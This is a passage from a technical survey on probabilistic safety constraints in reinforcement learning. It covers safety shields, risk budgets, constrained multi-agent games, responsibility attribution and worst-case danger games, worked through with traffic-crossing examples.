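The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it can let an unsafe one through. In the left-right example, it allows the risky action on whichever side the agent arrives, so a policy that takes the risk on both sides has a danger probability of 1. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it may block any policy that could still turn out to be unsafe, given what the agent has done so far. In the same example, it blocks the risky action on both sides.

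Between these two are the saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. In the left-right example, one saturated shield allows the risky action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. Another allows it with any probability on the left and never on the right. Each is a rectangle that cannot be extended without leaving the triangle, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one to another. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

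They approximate one from data instead. Their procedure starts with the classical shield and goes through a log of choices the agent tried to make, each with the history that led to it. It adds a choice to the allowed set if the most dangerous policy under the enlarged shield still has a danger probability of at most δ. The order of the log matters because risk granted to an early entry is no longer available for later ones. An online version collects the log while the agent runs but updates the shield only between runs. If it updated during a run, it would allow the risky action on the left in a run that went left and the one on the right in a run that went right, so the agent's policy could take both risks.

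Heck and colleagues tested the shields on several simulated tasks. The table gives their results for a delivery drone that ignored safety, with a threshold of 0.2. "Allowed" is the share of the drone's choices that the shield let through.

| Shield | Small map, danger probability | Small map, allowed | Large map, danger probability | Large map, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
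| Classical, ratio or pessimistic | 0.000 | 20.7% | 0.000 | 16.0% |
| Additive | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 96.7% |
| Built online | 0.160 | 53.8% | 0.197 | 73.3% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 65.6% | 0.200 | 74.3% |
| Built from a log, memoryless | 0.054 | 23.9% | 0.000 | 16.0% |

The pessimistic shield was no better in practice than a ban on all avoidable risk, and the optimistic shield broke the threshold on both maps. The shields built online and from a log with full histories used most or all of the permitted risk and allowed between 2.6 and 4.6 times as many choices as the classical shield. The memoryless shield barely improved on the classical one on the small map and matched it on the large one. The additive shield did best on the large map, where it happened to stay within the threshold, but it did nothing on the small one.

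The constructed shields need a lot of data (one million steps in the offline case), and they work well only if the agent keeps returning to the same histories. For a drone that moved at random on the small map, the shield built from a log allowed 72.2% of choices, the same share as the classical shield. The memoryless version, which pools all histories that end in the same state, allowed 81.2%.

### Dividing a risk budget

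Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get further by also requiring the agent to specify in advance how much risk to reserve for each situation that could arise by chance.

They add a number to every state: the risk budget, or the danger probability that the agent may still spend from that point onward. It starts at δ. At each step the agent chooses its action probabilities and also assigns a budget to every possible next state, subject to two rules:

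- the average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current budget;
- the budget of each next state s′ is at least β(s′), or at least the upper bound on β if the exact value is unknown.

The second rule means that a danger state always has a budget of 1, which is enough to prove safety. The average budget never rises, so it is still at most δ after any number of steps. Each run that has entered danger by then has a budget of 1, and the other budgets are not negative, so the share of runs in danger is at most δ.

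For example, take two junctions and a risk threshold of 0.05. At the first, the other driver goes one time in ten, so going carries a risk of 0.02. The second is quiet with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2. Going there carries a risk of 0.02 when it is quiet and 0.2 when it is busy, because another driver always goes when it is busy.

Suppose the ego agent goes at the first junction. With probability 0.02 it crashes, which uses up 0.02 of the budget and leaves 0.03. It reaches the quiet junction with probability 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784 and the busy one with probability 0.196. The two budgets therefore have to satisfy

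0.784 × (quiet budget) + 0.196 × (busy budget) ≤ 0.03.

If the agent assigns a budget of 0.02 to the quiet junction, it can always go at that junction. This uses about 0.0157 of the overall budget and leaves enough to assign 0.073 to the busy junction, where the agent may then go with probability 0.37. If the agent instead gave both junctions the same budget, each would get about 0.031. That is more than the agent can use at the quiet junction, and it lets the agent go at the busy one with probability of only about 0.15.

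If a run reaches the busy junction, its budget rises from 0.05 to 0.073. The rules permit this because only the average budget across runs has to stay the same.

The lower limit on budgets matters when some risk is unavoidable. If an agent waiting at the busy junction had a 1% chance of being hit from behind, β there would be 0.01. If the agent had assigned the junction a budget of zero, every action available there would exceed it.

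The construction doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. In the left-right example, the agent begins with a budget of 0.5 and can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or anything in between. Every safe policy corresponds to some division, and no division allows both risks. The theorem applies to shields that must evaluate an arbitrary policy from its actions alone. Here the agent must also declare its division before it moves randomly to the left or right, so in effect it picks its own saturated shield.

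Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the enlarged MDP is safe. An agent can therefore learn there by ordinary trial and error, and each policy it tries has a danger probability of at most δ, as Isele and colleagues asked. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, with the exact β, the best policy in the enlarged MDP earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. With an upper bound in place of β, the reward approaches this optimum as the bound tightens, provided some policy has a danger probability strictly below δ.

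Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated environments with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with about 100,000 states, a limit of 1% and games of up to 1,000 steps. The agent stayed within its limit throughout training in all six. Two widely used methods that limit expected cost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, seemed to learn the constraint, but neither maximised the reward in all of the environments. Because such tight limits are difficult for these methods, the researchers also compared them with the limit loosened to 0.5. CPO then reached the best policy in two environments, though much more slowly, and PPO-Lagrangian still failed to converge.

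The method makes the learning problem larger, since the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. It also requires knowing the safety-relevant part of the transition function before training begins. In Pac-Man, this part covers how the agent and the ghost move, but not where the coins are.

### Why the best policy may need memory

An agent that only maximises reward in an MDP can ignore the past, but under a probability constraint it may have to take the past into account. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attribute this to the agent discounting its rewards while danger counts in full whenever it occurs.

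An endless row of identical junctions shows the effect. The other driver goes a quarter of the time, so each Go carries a risk of 0.05, which equals the threshold. A memoryless policy goes with the same probability at every junction. If this probability is positive, the agent will eventually crash, so the only safe memoryless policy is to wait forever, which earns nothing. But an agent that goes at the first junction and waits at all the others has a danger probability of exactly 0.05 and an expected gain of 0.95. To follow this policy, it has to remember whether it has already gone.

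The agent needs to remember only its remaining risk budget. With a budget of 0.05, it goes, which uses the whole budget and leaves zero for the next junction. With a budget of zero, it waits. This policy is memoryless in the enlarged MDP because the budget is part of the state.

### Risk budgets without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) drops the requirement that the agent know the transition function. Its method, ProSh, replaces β with a cost critic, a learned estimate of the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after each action. The shield then mixes the agent's proposed policy with the action that has the lowest estimated cost, giving that action just enough weight to stay within the budget.

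ProSh bounds the expected discounted cost, not the probability of danger. If the critic's error is at most Δ for every state and action, and γ is the discount factor for costs, the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, this margin is 2. That may be tolerable for a cost limit of 10, but if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to entering danger and sets a limit of 0.05, the resulting bound of 2.05 is useless. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would require a critic accurate to within 0.00005 everywhere, including in states the agent has rarely visited.

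The result about reward is weaker too, as it covers only deterministic environments. When chance determines the next state, ProSh divides the budget according to the critic's estimates, and the agent can't choose the division. In the example with two junctions, the lowest achievable cost is zero at both, so both would receive the same budget and the agent would again go at the busy one about 15% of the time. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli suggest that another learned function could guide the division.

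In experiments on six robot-control tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout on two tasks and after a few steps on two more. On the remaining two, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, its average cost was near or below the limit, with some violations. The only method that was consistently safer, PPO-Saute, earned almost no reward on those two tasks. These results are averages over three training runs per task, so they don't show how often individual runs exceeded the limit.

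### Is finding a safe policy NP-hard?

If the MDP is known, an algorithm can compute β, check whether a safe policy exists and produce one if it does, all in polynomial time. This seems to contradict a result by Moldovan and Abbeel, who proved that restricting an agent to "guaranteed safe policies" is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

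The two results define safety differently. Moldovan and Abbeel base their definition on ergodicity, the property that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and count an agent as safe if it keeps the ability to return. A rover that drives into a crater with smooth, steep walls loses this ability, even if nothing damages it. A rover that tips over and rights itself can still return, although a designer might well class tipping over as a danger state. In the crossing game, an agent can't go back through a one-way junction, so by this standard even a crossing without incident could count as unsafe.

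The problem seems to be hard more because the environment is unknown than because the agent must be able to return. If the transition function is known, the best chance of getting home from each state is another fixed point, with home in place of danger and a maximum in place of the minimum, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. But Moldovan and Abbeel study exploration, where the agent doesn't yet know the transition function and needs a way back that works across the possible environments. In a workshop version of the paper, they describe three formulations of safety and reduce all of them to "policy coupling" problems. In practice, they use an efficient algorithm that searches only part of the guaranteed safe set. It may miss the best safe policy, but in a simulation of Martian terrain it explored better than classical methods.

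Later work often requires both kinds of safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm for an agent that doesn't know in advance which actions are safe and must avoid both unsafe actions and actions that could leave it stuck. The paper contrasts this with an earlier definition by Geibel and Wysotzki, who measure risk as the probability of reaching a known set of undesirable states. The danger that β measures is risk in their sense.

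Finding one safe policy is easy, but some researchers look for the memoryless set of allowed actions that scores highest on a measure of permissiveness. This problem is close to β, and Heck and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard even in a known MDP.

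## How other agents change the safe policy set

With several agents, safety is a property of the joint policy. In the crossing game, for example, a threshold of 0.05 requires pq ≤ 0.25, and knowing p alone usually doesn't tell us whether the pair (p, q) meets this condition.

### The safe set depends on what the others do

For a given q, the ego agent's safe policies are those with p ≤ 0.25/q. This allows every p when q = 0.2, but only p ≤ 0.25 when q = 1.

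*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) defines each agent's feasible set as a function of the other agents' policies. Its example is also an intersection, where no agent can tell whether an action will cause a collision without knowing what the others are doing.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* that other agents can even leave an agent with no safe policy. This can't happen in the crossing game, because waiting is always safe. But suppose a driver who goes has a 6% chance of sliding into a car that waits. If the other driver always goes, the ego agent's danger probability is 0.06 when it waits and 0.2 when it goes, so no policy meets a threshold of 0.05. The ego agent has a safe policy only if the other driver goes with probability at most 5/6.

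### Safe changes do not combine

Suppose both drivers start by going a fifth of the time, which gives a danger probability of 0.008. The ego agent considers always going, calculates a danger probability of 0.04 for the pair (1, 0.2), and concludes that the change is safe. The other driver does the same for (0.2, 1) and reaches the same conclusion. Both calculations are correct, but if both drivers make the change, the pair becomes (1, 1) and the danger probability rises to 0.2.

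The same problem arises when people test software agents one at a time. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a minimal example with three capabilities to prove that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that no method yet exists for auditing such combinations.

One remedy is to let only one agent change its policy at a time. In the training method of Alatur and colleagues, every agent calculates how much it could gain by changing its policy within the constraint, but only the one with the most to gain changes. The agents then repeat the calculation from the new joint policy. In the crossing game, if the ego agent moves first, it goes from 0.2 to 1, after which the other driver can only go from 0.2 to 0.25. The pair stays safe throughout, but the order of moves determines who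 gets to cross.

Jordan and Kamgarpour instead let all agents move at once but limit the size of their steps. The largest permitted step shrinks as the joint policy approaches the constraint limit and as the number of agents grows, so that their combined movement can't use up the remaining margin. In a simulation with the constraint x₁x₂ ≤ 0.15, which has the same form as pq ≤ 0.25, the agents never left the safe region. The guarantee covers potential games, in which a single function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own policy. The crossing game is one, with the function p + q − 0.2pq. The guarantee also requires exact information about the constraint and a safe joint policy to start from. Both drivers can start by waiting, but in general, finding a safe starting point is NP-hard even with two agents.

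### The safe set can lose its convex shape

A set is convex if the average of any two members is also a member. Linear programming can efficiently find the best point of a convex set with flat sides, even in large problems.

With one agent, the shape of the safe set depends on how we describe a policy. Suppose a driver takes a mountain road with probability x and, once there, overtakes with probability y. Overtaking causes a crash with probability 0.2, so the danger probability is 0.2xy. The policies (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) are both safe at a threshold of 0.05, but their midpoint, (0.625, 0.625), is unsafe because its danger probability is about 0.078.

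This problem disappears if we describe a policy by how often each state and action occurs, which researchers call its occupancy measure. The driver overtakes in 25% of runs under both safe policies, and therefore also under the average of their occupancy measures. The driver can achieve this average by taking the mountain road 62.5% of the time and overtaking on 40% of those trips. The danger probability is then 0.05. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general result for a finite horizon. The occupancy measures of an MDP form a convex polytope, a shape with finitely many flat sides, and each limit on an expected cost adds a linear inequality. The danger probability is itself an expected cost, with a cost of 1 for the first entry into danger.

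Two independent drivers at a junction can't use the same solution. The pairs (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) are safe, but their midpoint again has a danger probability of 0.078. If we average how often each joint action occurs under the two pairs, both drivers go in 25% of runs and each goes alone in 37.5%, so each driver goes in 62.5% of runs. But if two drivers each go 62.5% of the time independently, both will go in about 39% of runs. The mountain driver could reduce overtaking to 40% because it chose after seeing which road it was on, whereas a driver at the junction has to choose without knowing whether the other is about to go.

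Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how independence changes the problem for any number of cooperating agents. It adds an equation for every state and joint action, which in the crossing game is

P(both go) = P(ego agent goes) × P(other agent goes).

The right-hand side multiplies two frequencies, so the equation is quadratic, and the measures that satisfy it do not form a convex set. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the resulting optimisation problem. The difficulty comes from combining independence with a safety limit. Without the limit, a cooperating team always has an optimal deterministic policy, so its members have no random choices to correlate. If the limit stays but the agents may correlate their actions, the problem is a linear programme again.

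The ego agent's problem remains convex when the other agents' policies are fixed. In the crossing game, its safe values of p always form an interval starting at 0. Non-convexity is a problem for a designer who must choose several agents' policies together.

### Why a shared signal restores convexity

If both drivers watch the same fair coin, they can play (1, 0.25) on heads and (0.25, 1) on tails. The danger probability is 0.05 either way, so it is 0.05 overall, and each driver goes 62.5% of the time. Any two safe joint policies can be mixed like this and stay safe, because the danger probability of a mixture is the average of the danger probabilities of its parts. The quadratic equation no longer applies, and the only constraint left is a linear limit on how often both drivers go.

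With the coin, each driver also crosses more often and has an expected gain of 0.575, compared with 0.45 if both independently go half the time. The danger probability is the same in both cases.

A traffic light is a signal of this kind. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a light shows green to one driver at random and red to the other, so each goes half the time and they never collide. If the only rule is that exactly one driver must go, they can also satisfy it by both going on red and waiting on green. But the signal works only if the drivers interpret it the same way. If one goes on green and the other goes on red, both will go at once in half of all crossings.

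Without such a signal, it can be unsafe to replace the limit with an adjustable penalty on expected cost, as many training methods do. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a single agent, the best penalty gives the same optimal value as the original constraint.

Alatur and colleagues give a counterexample with two independent agents who share a reward. They earn 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2 and 2 if they differ. Choosing action 2 together has a cost of 1, and the expected cost must be at most 0.5. The best safe policy is for each to choose action 2 about 71% of the time, which earns 3.09. The optimal Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per unit of cost, is 1. With that penalty, the agents do equally well if both always choose action 1 or both always choose action 2. But always choosing action 1 earns only 3, and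 always choosing action 2 has twice the allowed cost. If the agents could use a shared coin flip to pick which action both take, they would earn 3.5 on average at an expected cost of 0.5.

### The safe set moves when others learn

Suppose the ego agent always goes and the other driver goes with probability q = 0.1, so the danger probability is 0.02. The other driver then learns that going is to its advantage, and q rises by 0.01 a day. After 15 days q is 0.25 and the danger probability reaches the ego agent's limit of 0.05. On day 16 the ego agent's policy is no longer safe, although its behaviour has not changed, and by day 90 its danger probability is 0.2.

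The ego agent's expected gain falls only from 0.98 to 0.8 over the 90 days, while its danger probability rises tenfold, so its reward is a weak indicator of the danger. A safety test from the first day stays valid only while q is below 0.25, so whoever runs such a test should record which policies the other agents were using. The set of occupancy measures available to an agent also changes with the other agents' policies, even without a safety limit. In *Convex Markov Games* (2024), this set is explicitly a function of the opponents' policies.

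### Four ways to complete the definition

There are four main ways to supply the assumption about the other agents that Isele and colleagues' definition leaves open:

- the ego agent knows the others' policies;
- the others' policies come from a known distribution;
- the others may use any policy within some class;
- an equilibrium or an agreement fixes the others' policies.

The table applies them to a single crossing with a threshold of 0.05.

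| Assumption | Example | Safe policies for the ego agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known policy | q = 0.2 | every p |
| Known policy | q = 1 | p ≤ 0.25 |
| Known distribution | q = 0.1 with probability 0.9, q = 1 with probability 0.1 | every p |
| Any policy in a class | q ≤ 0.5 | p ≤ 0.5 |
| Any policy in a class | any q | p ≤ 0.25 |
| Agreement | each driver goes at most half the time | p ≤ 0.5 |

With the known distribution, the other driver goes 19% of the time on average. The danger probability is 0.2 × 0.19 × p, or 0.038p, so even an ego agent that always goes (p = 1) is within the threshold. But that agent's danger probability is 0.02 against a calm driver and 0.2 against an aggressive one. In 1,000 crossings, it would crash into 18 of about 900 calm drivers and 20 of about 100 aggressive ones, so a tenth of the encounters would produce over half the crashes. To make the threshold hold against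 each type separately, a designer has to treat the two types as a class, which brings the limit back down to p ≤ 0.25.

In longer games, the danger probability also depends on when the other driver is drawn. For an ego agent that goes at all ten junctions, it is about 0.25 if the agent meets the same driver each time and about 0.32 if it meets a new one each time, because ten drivers are more likely than one to include an aggressive driver.

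A policy that is safe against a whole class is also safe against each of its members and against any distribution over them. A bound based on the whole class is therefore the most cautious, and how cautious it is depends on the size of the class. An equilibrium or agreement can be less restrictive, but many pairs satisfy pq = 0.25, and the condition doesn't determine which one the drivers should settle on. Boufous and colleagues note that agents in such games may well choose policies that together break the constraint, and that the usual remedies are agreements, self-restraint or outside enforcement.

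### Whose failure is a violation?

Suppose the ego agent checks that the other driver goes a fifth of the time, and so decides to always go. The other driver then starts going every time too, and they crash. The ego agent's designer can say that only the other driver changed, but the other driver can reply that the ego agent could have restored safety by going less often.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, propose a way to divide responsibility after a crash. They start from the one run that actually happened and ask how likely the crash would have been if some of the agents had acted more safely. For each step and each group of agents (a "coalition"), they construct a counterfactual in three parts:

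- the members of the coalition choose the actions that minimise the danger probability;
- everyone else does what they actually did at that step;
- from the next step on, all agents act as safely as possible.

Adding up the resulting danger probabilities over all the steps gives one number per coalition. The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, then divides responsibility among the agents. If the agents switch to safe behaviour one after another, each gets credit for the drop in danger when it switches, averaged over all possible orders. Dividing each agent's credit by the total gives shares that add up to 1, called degrees of responsibility.

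In the crossing game, the danger probability is 0.2 if both drivers go and 0 if either switches to Wait. Whoever switches first removes all the danger, and each driver is first in half of the orders, so each is 50% responsible. These shares don't depend on p and q because the method uses only the drivers' actions in that run, so a driver who goes once in a hundred times gets the same share as one who always goes.

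Niu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated crashes based on scenarios from the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The method assigned full responsibility to a car that hit a stationary pedestrian and none to the car driving next to it. In the second crash, it split responsibility equally between a car making a U-turn and the oncoming motorcycle it collided with, and assigned none to a third vehicle. In the third, it assigned full responsibility to an SUV that pulled out of a petrol station into the path of a truck.

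These results partly reflect which alternatives the model gives each vehicle. The motorcycle is half responsible because it could have stopped. The truck has no responsibility because the model gave it no other action. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the law and driving norms, which might well assign less responsibility to a rider in the correct lane. They also leave chain collisions to future work.

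### How the counterfactual changes the answer

An agent can avoid responsibility for a reckless first move if we assume that everyone acts safely afterwards. Suppose the ego agent pulls out in front of a driver who then has one chance to brake, and who brakes only half the time. This time the driver doesn't brake, and they crash. Under the method of Niu and colleagues, the ego agent has no responsibility, because pulling out adds no danger if the driver is certain to brake. If we instead assume that the driver still brakes only half the time after the first step, pulling out carried a danger probability of 0.5, and the ego agent's share of responsibility rises to a third.

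*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a different counterfactual. It evaluates policies rather than a single run, and the coalition keeps to its actual policies while everyone outside it tries to prevent the crash. In the paper's example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If they had tried to brake, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. Even if both had braked, they would have crashed with probability 0.12, so the cars share responsibility for only the remaining 0.88. Car 1's share is 0.64 and car 2's is 0.24, because car 1 was better able to stop.

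Dividing blame this way can also discourage an agent from reducing danger. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show that under the Shapley value, an agent can get more blame for a policy that improves the outcome. For example, suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. If both pull over, they pass safely. If only the ego agent pulls over, they collide with probability 0.2. If the ego agent stops in the road instead, they collide with probability 0.15 whatever the other driver does.

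If the other driver does not pull over, the ego agent reduces the danger from 0.2 to 0.15 by stopping instead of pulling over. But under the method of Niu and colleagues, stopping raises its degree of responsibility from 12.5% to 50%, because it rules out the perfectly safe outcome that the other driver could still have brought about. An agent trained to minimise its degree of responsibility would therefore pull over, even though stopping is less dangerous.

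A simpler rule assigns each agent blame equal to the danger it could have removed on its own. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this rule never penalises an improvement, but the total blame can exceed the total danger. In the crossing game, each driver could have removed the full 0.2 by waiting, so the blame adds up to 0.4. Their own method neither penalises improvements nor assigns too much blame, but it leaves some of the danger unassigned.

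The biggest question for probabilistic safety is what counts as acting safely. All these methods compare an agent with the safest policy available, which in the crossing game is never going. Suppose the drivers have agreed to go at most half the time. The other driver keeps to the agreement, but the ego agent always goes, so the danger probability is 0.1, twice the threshold. If the baseline is always waiting, the two drivers are equally responsible, because either could have prevented every crash. If the baseline is the agreement, the ego agent is fully responsible, because the other driver was already following it and the ego agent could have lowered the danger probability to 0.05 by going half the time.

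## Bounds that hold against any behaviour of the others

The most cautious way to complete the definition is to assume nothing about the other agents. A policy is then safe only if its danger probability is at most δ whatever the others do, even if they coordinate to cause a crash. At a single crossing, this gives the earlier limit of p ≤ 0.25.

### The danger game

To find such policies, we replace all the other agents with a single opponent. The ego agent chooses a policy π to minimise the danger probability, and the opponent chooses a policy σ to maximise it, so the game is zero-sum. The resulting upper bound on the danger probability holds however the other drivers behave, even though few real drivers want a crash.

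Let W(π) be the supremum of the danger probabilities that opponents can force against π. The safe policy set contains the policies with W(π) ≤ δ. Let v(s) be the lowest W(π) that the ego agent can achieve from state s. In the single-agent case, v(s) corresponds to β. A safe policy exists exactly when v(s) ≤ δ at the start state.

Treating the other agents as a single opponent doesn't loosen the bound on a given policy. Once the ego agent has fixed its policy, the opponent faces an MDP and never needs to randomise to make the danger state as likely as possible. Separate agents who all see the state can each carry out their part of a deterministic plan without a shared signal, so ten independent drivers could do as much harm as one controller directing all ten.

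### One small game in every state

The calculation runs backward, as before. Let v₀(s) be 1 in danger states and 0 elsewhere. In any state that isn't dangerous,

vₙ(s) = min over x, max over b, of Σₐ x(a) Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) vₙ₋₁(s′),

where x is a list of action probabilities for the ego agent, b is an action of the opponent, and the inner sum runs over the next states s′.

For a given state, these numbers form a table with one row per ego action and one column per opponent action. Each entry is the danger probability for that pair of actions. The ego agent looks for the mixture of actions that minimises the danger probability under the worst opponent action. This is a matrix game, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that linear programming solves it. For a fixed horizon of T steps, T rounds of this calculation give the exact answer.

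At a crossing, the table contains 0.2 for Go against Go and 0 everywhere else, so the ego agent waits and v is 0. Randomising helps when no single action is safe against everything the others might do. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow track, and each swerves to the north or south side at the same moment. If they pick the same side, they crash with probability 0.08. An ego agent that always swerves north has a worst-case danger probability of 0.08, but one that tosses a fair coin has 0.04 whatever the other driver does. With a threshold of 0.05, the coin-toss policy is safe and both deterministic policies are unsafe.

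In a turn-based game, only one side has a choice in each state, and the other side sees the move before replying. The calculation therefore needs no matrix game, only a minimum over actions in the ego agent's states and a maximum over actions in the opponent's. If the ego agent has to swerve first, randomising does not help, v is 0.08, and no policy is safe. If the opponent swerves first, v is 0.

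### What each side can guarantee

The lowest danger probability that the ego agent can guarantee equals the highest that the opponent can guarantee, at least as a limit. This common number is the value of the game. For a finite horizon, the equality follows from applying von Neumann's minimax theorem to the table in each state, and Chatterjee and colleagues cite a proof for an infinite horizon. No ego policy can guarantee a danger probability below v, so v does not overestimate the danger from a hostile opponent.

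The ego agent also has an optimal memoryless policy, even over an infinite horizon. In each state, it plays the mixture that solves the table filled in with v. Whatever the opponent does, the average of v over the next states is then at most the current v. Danger states have v = 1, so the probability of being in danger never exceeds v at the start state. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Chatterjee, 2008) notes that some optimal policies require irrational probabilities.

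The opponent may have no optimal policy, only near-optimal ones. Suppose a hostile drone decides each second whether to strike or hold, while the ego agent decides whether to fire its only decoy. If the drone strikes in the same second that the ego agent fires, the ego agent escapes for good. If the drone strikes at any other time, it hits. If the ego agent fires while the drone holds, the decoy is wasted and the drone will certainly hit the agent later.

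A drone that strikes with probability 0.01 each second hits the ego agent with probability at least 0.99. If the ego agent never fires, it is eventually hit, and if it fires in a given second, it escapes only if the drone strikes in that same second. The drone can bring its chance of a hit as close to 1 as it likes by striking less often, but it can't reach 1. If the drone never strikes, the ego agent can stay safe by not firing, and if the drone might strike in some second, the ego agent can fire in that second and has some chance of escape.

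In turn-based games, both sides have optimal policies that are memoryless and deterministic. There are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so an algorithm that keeps finding better ones must eventually stop.

### Approaching the value from the safe side

Over an infinite horizon, value iteration understates the danger if it stops early, as it does with one agent. Chatterjee and colleagues add that no convergence rate was known for games with simultaneous moves, so users had no rule for when to stop.

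If the ego agent commits to a memoryless policy π, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP, and linear programming can compute the upper bound W(π) exactly. Strategy improvement repeatedly computes W for the current policy, fills in the table in each state with the results, and switches to a better mixture wherever one exists. Every policy it produces has a valid guarantee, so a designer can stop at any point and use the latest one.

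However, local improvements can stop while the danger probability is still above v. In the earlier three-state example, an agent that keeps making attempts has a danger probability of 0.2. If it stays put for one step and then resumes them, the probability is still 0.2, so the local test shows no improvement, even though staying put forever would reduce the probability to 0.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second kind of step, which solves an auxiliary turn-based game. They prove that the resulting bounds converge to v. Value iteration bounds v from the other side, so the calculation can stop when the gap is small enough. The auxiliary game can be exponentially large in the number of actions, and the number of rounds needed can be doubly exponential. The 2012 paper reports a "serious and irreparable error" in the convergence theorem of the 2008 version and proves the result for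 a modified algorithm.

Later work gives value iteration a reliable stopping rule. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) adds a second sequence that approaches the value from the other side. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, developed a bounded form of value iteration with guaranteed precision. They chose value iteration because it outperforms the alternatives in practice on MDPs and turn-based games.

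### How hard the problem is

If moves alternate and there is no randomness, an algorithm can solve the danger game in time proportional to the size of the game graph. If moves alternate but transitions are random, deciding whether v is below a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, so a yes and a no both have short proofs. A memoryless deterministic policy for the ego agent can prove that a safe policy exists, and one for the opponent can prove that none does. To check either proof, one fixes the given policy and solves the MDP that remains.

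Faster algorithms now exist for mean-payoff games, a wider class in which players compete over the average reward per step. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) explains that this class includes games decided by the final state reached. Turn-based danger games are of this kind. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for games with a fixed number of random positions, and cites a deterministic quasipolynomial algorithm for turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the game, but much more slowly than exponential time.

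Simultaneous moves make the problem harder. The threshold question is in PSPACE, so it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though the running time may be exponential. It is also at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem that nobody has shown to be in NP.

Even writing down a good policy can be infeasible. Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015) prove in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* that the avoiding player may need probabilities as small as one over a doubly exponential number. Such numbers grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has 309 digits at n = 10.

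Their example, a game called Purgatory Duel, is a series of escape attempts. Before each attempt, a fair coin decides which player is the escapee and which is the guard. The guard hides a number and the escapee guesses it. The escapee wins by guessing correctly N times in a row and loses by guessing too high. If the guess is too low, the attempt ends and a new one begins. The avoiding player wins if play never ends, but it can't rely on that, because its opponent is trying to escape in half of the attempts. It has to try to escape too, which takes the same finely balanced randomising that an attacker needs.

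These results concern play without a time limit. With a fixed horizon, as in most applications, the ego agent needs to solve only one matrix game per state and step, though its best policy may depend on how many steps remain.

### A risk budget against an opponent

The single-agent risk budget also works against an opponent, with two changes. The average of the next budgets must be at most the current budget for *every* action the opponent could take, and the budget in each next state s′ must be at least v(s′). The earlier proof then holds whatever the opponent does, so the danger probability stays within the starting budget.

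In the repeated crossing game, suppose the ego agent has a budget b and goes with probability p. If the other driver goes, they crash with probability 0.2p and otherwise continue with a new budget b′. The rule requires 0.2p + (1 − 0.2p)b′ ≤ b, so the largest permitted budget is

b′ = (b − 0.2p)/(1 − 0.2p).

If the other driver waits, there was no danger in that round, and the ego agent keeps b.

With b = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the ego agent's remaining risk budget is about 0.031 if the other driver goes and 0.05 if the other driver waits. If the other driver goes in both of the first two rounds and the ego agent uses p = 0.1 each time, about 0.011 remains, so p can be at most 0.054 in the third round.

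The amount of risk the ego agent deducts from its budget depends on p, so it makes the deduction even if its random choice came out as Wait. It can't deduct risk only in the rounds when it actually goes, because each Go against a driver who also goes carries a risk of 0.2, four times the whole budget.

Observing the other driver can let the ego agent cross much more often. An agent that goes with the same probability p in all ten rounds must keep p below about 0.0256 to be safe against a driver who always goes. An agent with a budget can go with probability 0.25 in each round until the first time the other driver goes. That uses up the budget, and the agent then waits for the rest of the game. If the other driver always waits, the agent with a budget gets across 2.5 times on average, compared with about 0.26 for the fixed policy.

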